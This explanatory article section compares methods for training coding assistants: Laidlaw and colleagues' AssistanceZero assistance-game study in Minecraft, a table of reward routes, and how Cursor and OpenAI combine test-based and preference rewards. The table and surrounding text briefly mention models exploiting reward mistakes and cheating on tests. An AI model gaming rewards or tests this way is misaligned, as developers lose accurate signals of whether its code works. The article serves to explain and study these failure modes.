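Assistance games were previously too hard to solve except in tiny examples, because the assistant has to plan for every goal the person might have. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a larger one, based on the building game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A person has a particular house in mind, and an assistant that can't see the plan helps to build it. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

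A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the blocks the assistant placed early in training were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned board games such as chess by looking ahead at possible moves. AssistanceZero also predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn a reward, and uses both predictions to plan.

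| Simulated builder working with | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best standard method | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra row. A coding assistant that did the same would respond to one deleted comment by removing similar comments elsewhere.

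In a study with real players, AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions they needed. The players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by pretraining and fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but the fine-tuned assistant wasn't trained with RLHF, so the study doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF.

Building in Minecraft is also very different from developing software. The researchers could score every block because they knew what the finished house should look like. Nobody has a plan like that for a program that a developer is still designing. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the hidden goal in a coding task could be a set of tests, but then the assistant would not account for anything the tests leave out. It would also need an accurate model of how developers behave. If that model assumed that developers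 always object to mistakes, the assistant would treat silence as approval, even though the developer may not have read the change.

Laidlaw and colleagues think their assistance-game approach could extend to AI pair programmers, but they haven't tested it there. Assistance games best explain why an assistant should ask questions, but so far they have produced the least evidence about code.

### How the routes compare

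| Route | What it can observe | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | What people prefer, including tastes they can't explain | Many judgments, or a product with many users | People approve of errors, and the model exploits the reward's mistakes |
| Verifiable rewards | Whether code passes a check | Building tasks and sound tests | Bad tests, missing tests and cheating |
| Direct preference learning | The same comparisons as RLHF | Comparisons, but no reward model | Good answers can become less likely, and the model may memorise examples |
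| Feedback in words | What was wrong and how to fix it | Skilled annotators, or a model that writes good comments | Wrong comments, or a model that can't use them |
| Written principles | Whether an output seems to follow a stated rule | Writing the rules and checking the judge | Vague or conflicting rules, and a judge with systematic biases |
| Assistance games | What a person's actions reveal about her goal | Simulated goals, a model of human behaviour and a great deal of planning | Wrong assumptions about either goals or people |

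RLHF's one clear advantage in this table is that it can learn preferences nobody has managed to write down. Tests, examples and automatic tools are usually better for correctness and security. Ranking the methods as if a laboratory had to choose only one is therefore a little artificial.

### How laboratories combine them

Cursor mixed these methods to train Composer 2.5. It began with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning with both tests and hints. The reward also favoured brief and elegant output, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor had trained an earlier version, Composer 1.5, on developers' live reactions. OpenAI also mixed methods for codex-1, using both human preferences and tests.

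How a laboratory combines its rewards matters as much as which rewards it chooses. Suppose it gives 1 point for passing the tests and up to 2 for developers' approval. Function A is correct but awkwardly written, so it gets 1 for the tests and 0.4 for approval. Function B is neat but faulty, so it gets 0 for the tests and 1.6 for approval. If the laboratory adds the points, B scores higher, with 1.6 to A's 1.4.

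The laboratory could instead count approval only when the code passes. Function B would then get nothing and function A would still get 1.4. Approval would rank correct programs, which is what people are needed for, and could no longer make up for a wrong answer. But a correct solution that fails because it doesn't use the name `get_annotation` would also get nothing, however much developers liked it. The rule makes sense for tests that someone has checked carefully, and simple addition may be safer for the rest.

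Cursor's announcement doesn't explain how Composer 2.5's training weighs the tests against elegance, brevity and the hints. Without that explanation, or a version of the model trained without one of these signals, outsiders can't tell how much of its behaviour comes from passing tests and how much from someone's opinion of its code.
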